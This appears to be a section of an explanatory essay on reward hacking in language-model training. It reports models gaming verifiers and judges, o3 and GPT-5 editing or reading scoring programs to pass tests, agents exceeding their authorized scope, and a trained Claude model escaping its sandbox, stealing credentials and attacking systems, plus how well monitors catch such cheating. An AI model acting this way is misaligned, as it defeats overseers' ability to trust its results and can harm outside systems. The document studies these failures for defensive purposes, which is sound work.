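Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it as a wrong answer. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judging examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set to produce Master-RM-7B. The new judge still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

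Multi-sub RM started from the same model but trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples, which reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the first sentences to the training data removed most of what remained, including an 11% acceptance rate for "Thought process:" on general reasoning questions. None of the ten test replies was in the training data, but several closely resemble the sentences that were. Phrases similar in meaning to a known exploit can also work. GPT-4o, for example, accepted "mental process" on 16% of GSM8K problems. A low rate on ten fixed replies is therefore weak evidence of what an optimizer with thousands of attempts might find.

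### A constant reply that wins a benchmark

An earlier result involved a much less natural input. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction, to benchmarks where GPT-4 was the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each reply with one from a reference model. Replies that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. A reply that imitated the judge's own template, and so confused it about which texts to compare, won 76.8%. With a prefix found by random search, the figure rose to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. (These win rates adjust for length.)

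People designed this exploit, so no policy had to discover it. A base policy would almost never write such a reply, because the reply imitates a template that the policy does not normally see. On another benchmark, the reply averaged about 200 tokens. If each token had a surprisal of 5 nats, the total would be 1,000 nats, which is the most that one point of reward can offset at β = 0.001. The self-praising replies are much closer to what a chatbot might write, and the judge was robust to them. So the 86.5% win rate shows that a bounded judge can be very wrong, but it is weak evidence that training would lead a policy to exploit the error.

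### More accurate verifiers can be easier to exploit

Fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers for mathematics and found that over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a more challenging dataset, often because of an unexpected format. Such rejections make honest passes only slightly rarer. If 22% of correct answers are rejected, a policy that answers correctly 30% of the time passes honestly about 23% of the time.

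False rejections waste training data, so the researchers added a language model to recheck every answer that the rules rejected. Using an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the trained policy's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned the same model on verification. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned version recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

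Training with the better verifier gave worse results. After about 450 iterations, the reward suddenly rose, but GPT-4o's grades for the same policy did not, and they later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long, meaningless text. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone.

The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier with both single symbols and gibberish, but never exploited the original. The verifiers' weaknesses before training did not clearly predict this. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of single symbols from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered that of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original's flaws. Chance could also explain the difference, since a run has to sample an exploit many times before it spreads.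 Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

Accuracy was a poor guide to robustness across verifiers too. Of the verifiers tested, General-Verifier recognized the largest share of correct answers, but adversarial replies fooled it up to 28.5% of the time in the main attack categories. The two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of adversarial replies in the same categories. In a training run with the larger version, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, and the policy kept improving. Huang, Zeng and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. Size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Although the larger xVerify is twice the size of the verifier that failed, the smaller one has only half a billion parameters and was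 at least as robust.

### Tests that a model can tamper with

A coding agent may be able to read or change the program that scores it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, described several cases of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 sometimes retrieved a correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, or changed the program's comparisons so that any output counted as correct.

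METR found such exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, appearing in at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. The exploits were concentrated on certain tasks. RE-Bench tasks are harder, but this may not explain the difference, because they also let the model see the whole scoring function, and METR used different agent software for them.

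These percentages describe the finished o3, which received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. METR treats the behavior as evidence of what o3 learned in training. METR's human testers are a rough comparison. They had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had used a similar exploit. If a base policy trained on human text uses such exploits about as rarely, reinforcement learning has made them much more common. Only a test of o3's starting checkpoint could confirm this.

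The two task sets also illustrate that exploits are much harder to find when the score is bounded. On RE-Bench, METR looked for unusually high scores and read those runs. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so METR had another model read the transcripts for signs of cheating and then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. METR compared both methods on one set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. High scores revealed three cases and the monitor found four, including two that both methods caught, for a total of five. If the methods miss cases independently, the likely total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six, so about one case escaped both. This estimate rests on very few cases, but it supports METR's warning that its counts may be significant underestimates.

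### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions. They told models that the instructions take priority, so a model can pass only by cheating. This is the limiting case of the pass/fail calculation, in which the probability of a correct pass is zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files. It passed 2.9% of a similar set based on LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems. No task in either set can be passed honestly, so impossibility alone does not determine how often a model cheats. The SWE-bench agents had more files to change and more tools to use, which may have made exploits easier to find.

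The benchmark cannot measure how much more often models cheat on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, because a model may pass an ordinary task honestly. One hint that they cheat more on impossible tasks is that the average cheating rate on one SWE-bench set rose from 33% to 38% when Zhong and colleagues let models see their failed tests and try again.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The odds of cheating fell by a factor of about 1,100, or 7 nats. An exploit's rarity therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. A developer who measures it with one prompt and trains with another could be wrong by far more than the sampling error.

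Forbidding an exploit may not be enough to stop it. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on a task where it often cheated. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the strict prompt lowered o3's cheating from over 85% to 33%, possibly because it also offered an alternative. When they let models end an impossible task by asking for human help, cheating on one SWE-bench set fell from 49% to 12% for o3 and from 54% to 9% for GPT-5, but fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

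Ordinary pass/fail training would discourage the policy from reporting that a task is impossible, because such a report scores 0 like any other failure. Suppose the base policy reports the problem once in a hundred tries and exploits the tests once in a million. If the grader gave these reports full marks, the optimal policy would make 10,000 reports for every exploit. But the grader would need to identify which tasks are impossible, or the policy could earn full marks by calling every task impossible.

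Penalizing the exploits that a monitor detects can still leave more exploits than correct answers. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems and 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In the last row of the pass/fail table, one try in a million is an exploit and one in a billion is a correct answer. If the monitor reliably catches 89% of the exploits and the grader fails them, the remaining exploits, which the monitor cannot detect, are still 110 times as common as correct answers. METR gives a similar warning about penalizing detected exploits and suggests using the detections to repair the scoring function instead.

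Repairs can be incomplete too. Zhong and colleagues found that preventing models from changing the tests worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. OpenAI's models cheated in more ways, several of which still worked. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance.

### What developers report

Developers now run similar tests before releasing a model. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that required using a graphical interface, discouraging cheating in the prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

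In September 2026, OpenAI described a test of whether models exceed their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards did so at a rate of 48%, compared with 0% for the new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. By the rule of three, a hundred trials without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

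These tests use finished models in artificial situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an exploit from training itself. Some computer-use training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the model then showed related behavior in computer-use tasks outside training. Anthropic audited all tasks of this type and removed the faulty ones from later runs. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in training at or near the lowest rate of any of its recent models.

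Some exploits remain rare even after training. An outside partner ran thousands of trials of Fable 5.1 in a restricted environment, and in one the model used a vulnerability to read files outside it. A test with a hundred trials would very probably have missed this.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 production training environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint they started from never made unauthorized attacks in these tests. In evaluations without a clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned.

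The trained model used attacks that never occurred in tests of the starting checkpoint, apparently because it had learned to pursue a high score by whatever means a task allowed. The surprisal of a particular attack before training would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk that the trained model would use it. But the researchers chose the 80 environments because they were exploitable, so the result cannot show how common such flaws are in production, or how much exploitation would follow if only a few environments had them.

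### Missing base rates

Most public evidence about real exploits consists of selected cases. METR focused on o3 because METR had many examples from that model. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their scope and used deception. Calculating a rate from such a list would require knowing how many runs the cases came from, and unreported incidents may differ from reported ones.

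Even when developers publish an exploit rate, it usually describes the trained model. A model that cheats on 40% of impossible tasks after training may have started at 10% or at one in a million. At 10%, a few dozen samples from the base policy would probably have revealed the exploit, whereas at one in a million, developers would have needed about 3 million samples per task for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

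The rate of honest passes, the other half of the ratio, is much easier to measure. A developer can sample the base policy a thousand times on each training task and count the passes. If there are none, the rate of honest passes is probably below 0.3%, and a fairly rare exploit could account for most of the passes that training later produces. The developer could drop such tasks, but the policy also has the most left to learn from them. Keeping them and reading the first passes on each would catch an exploit before it spreads.
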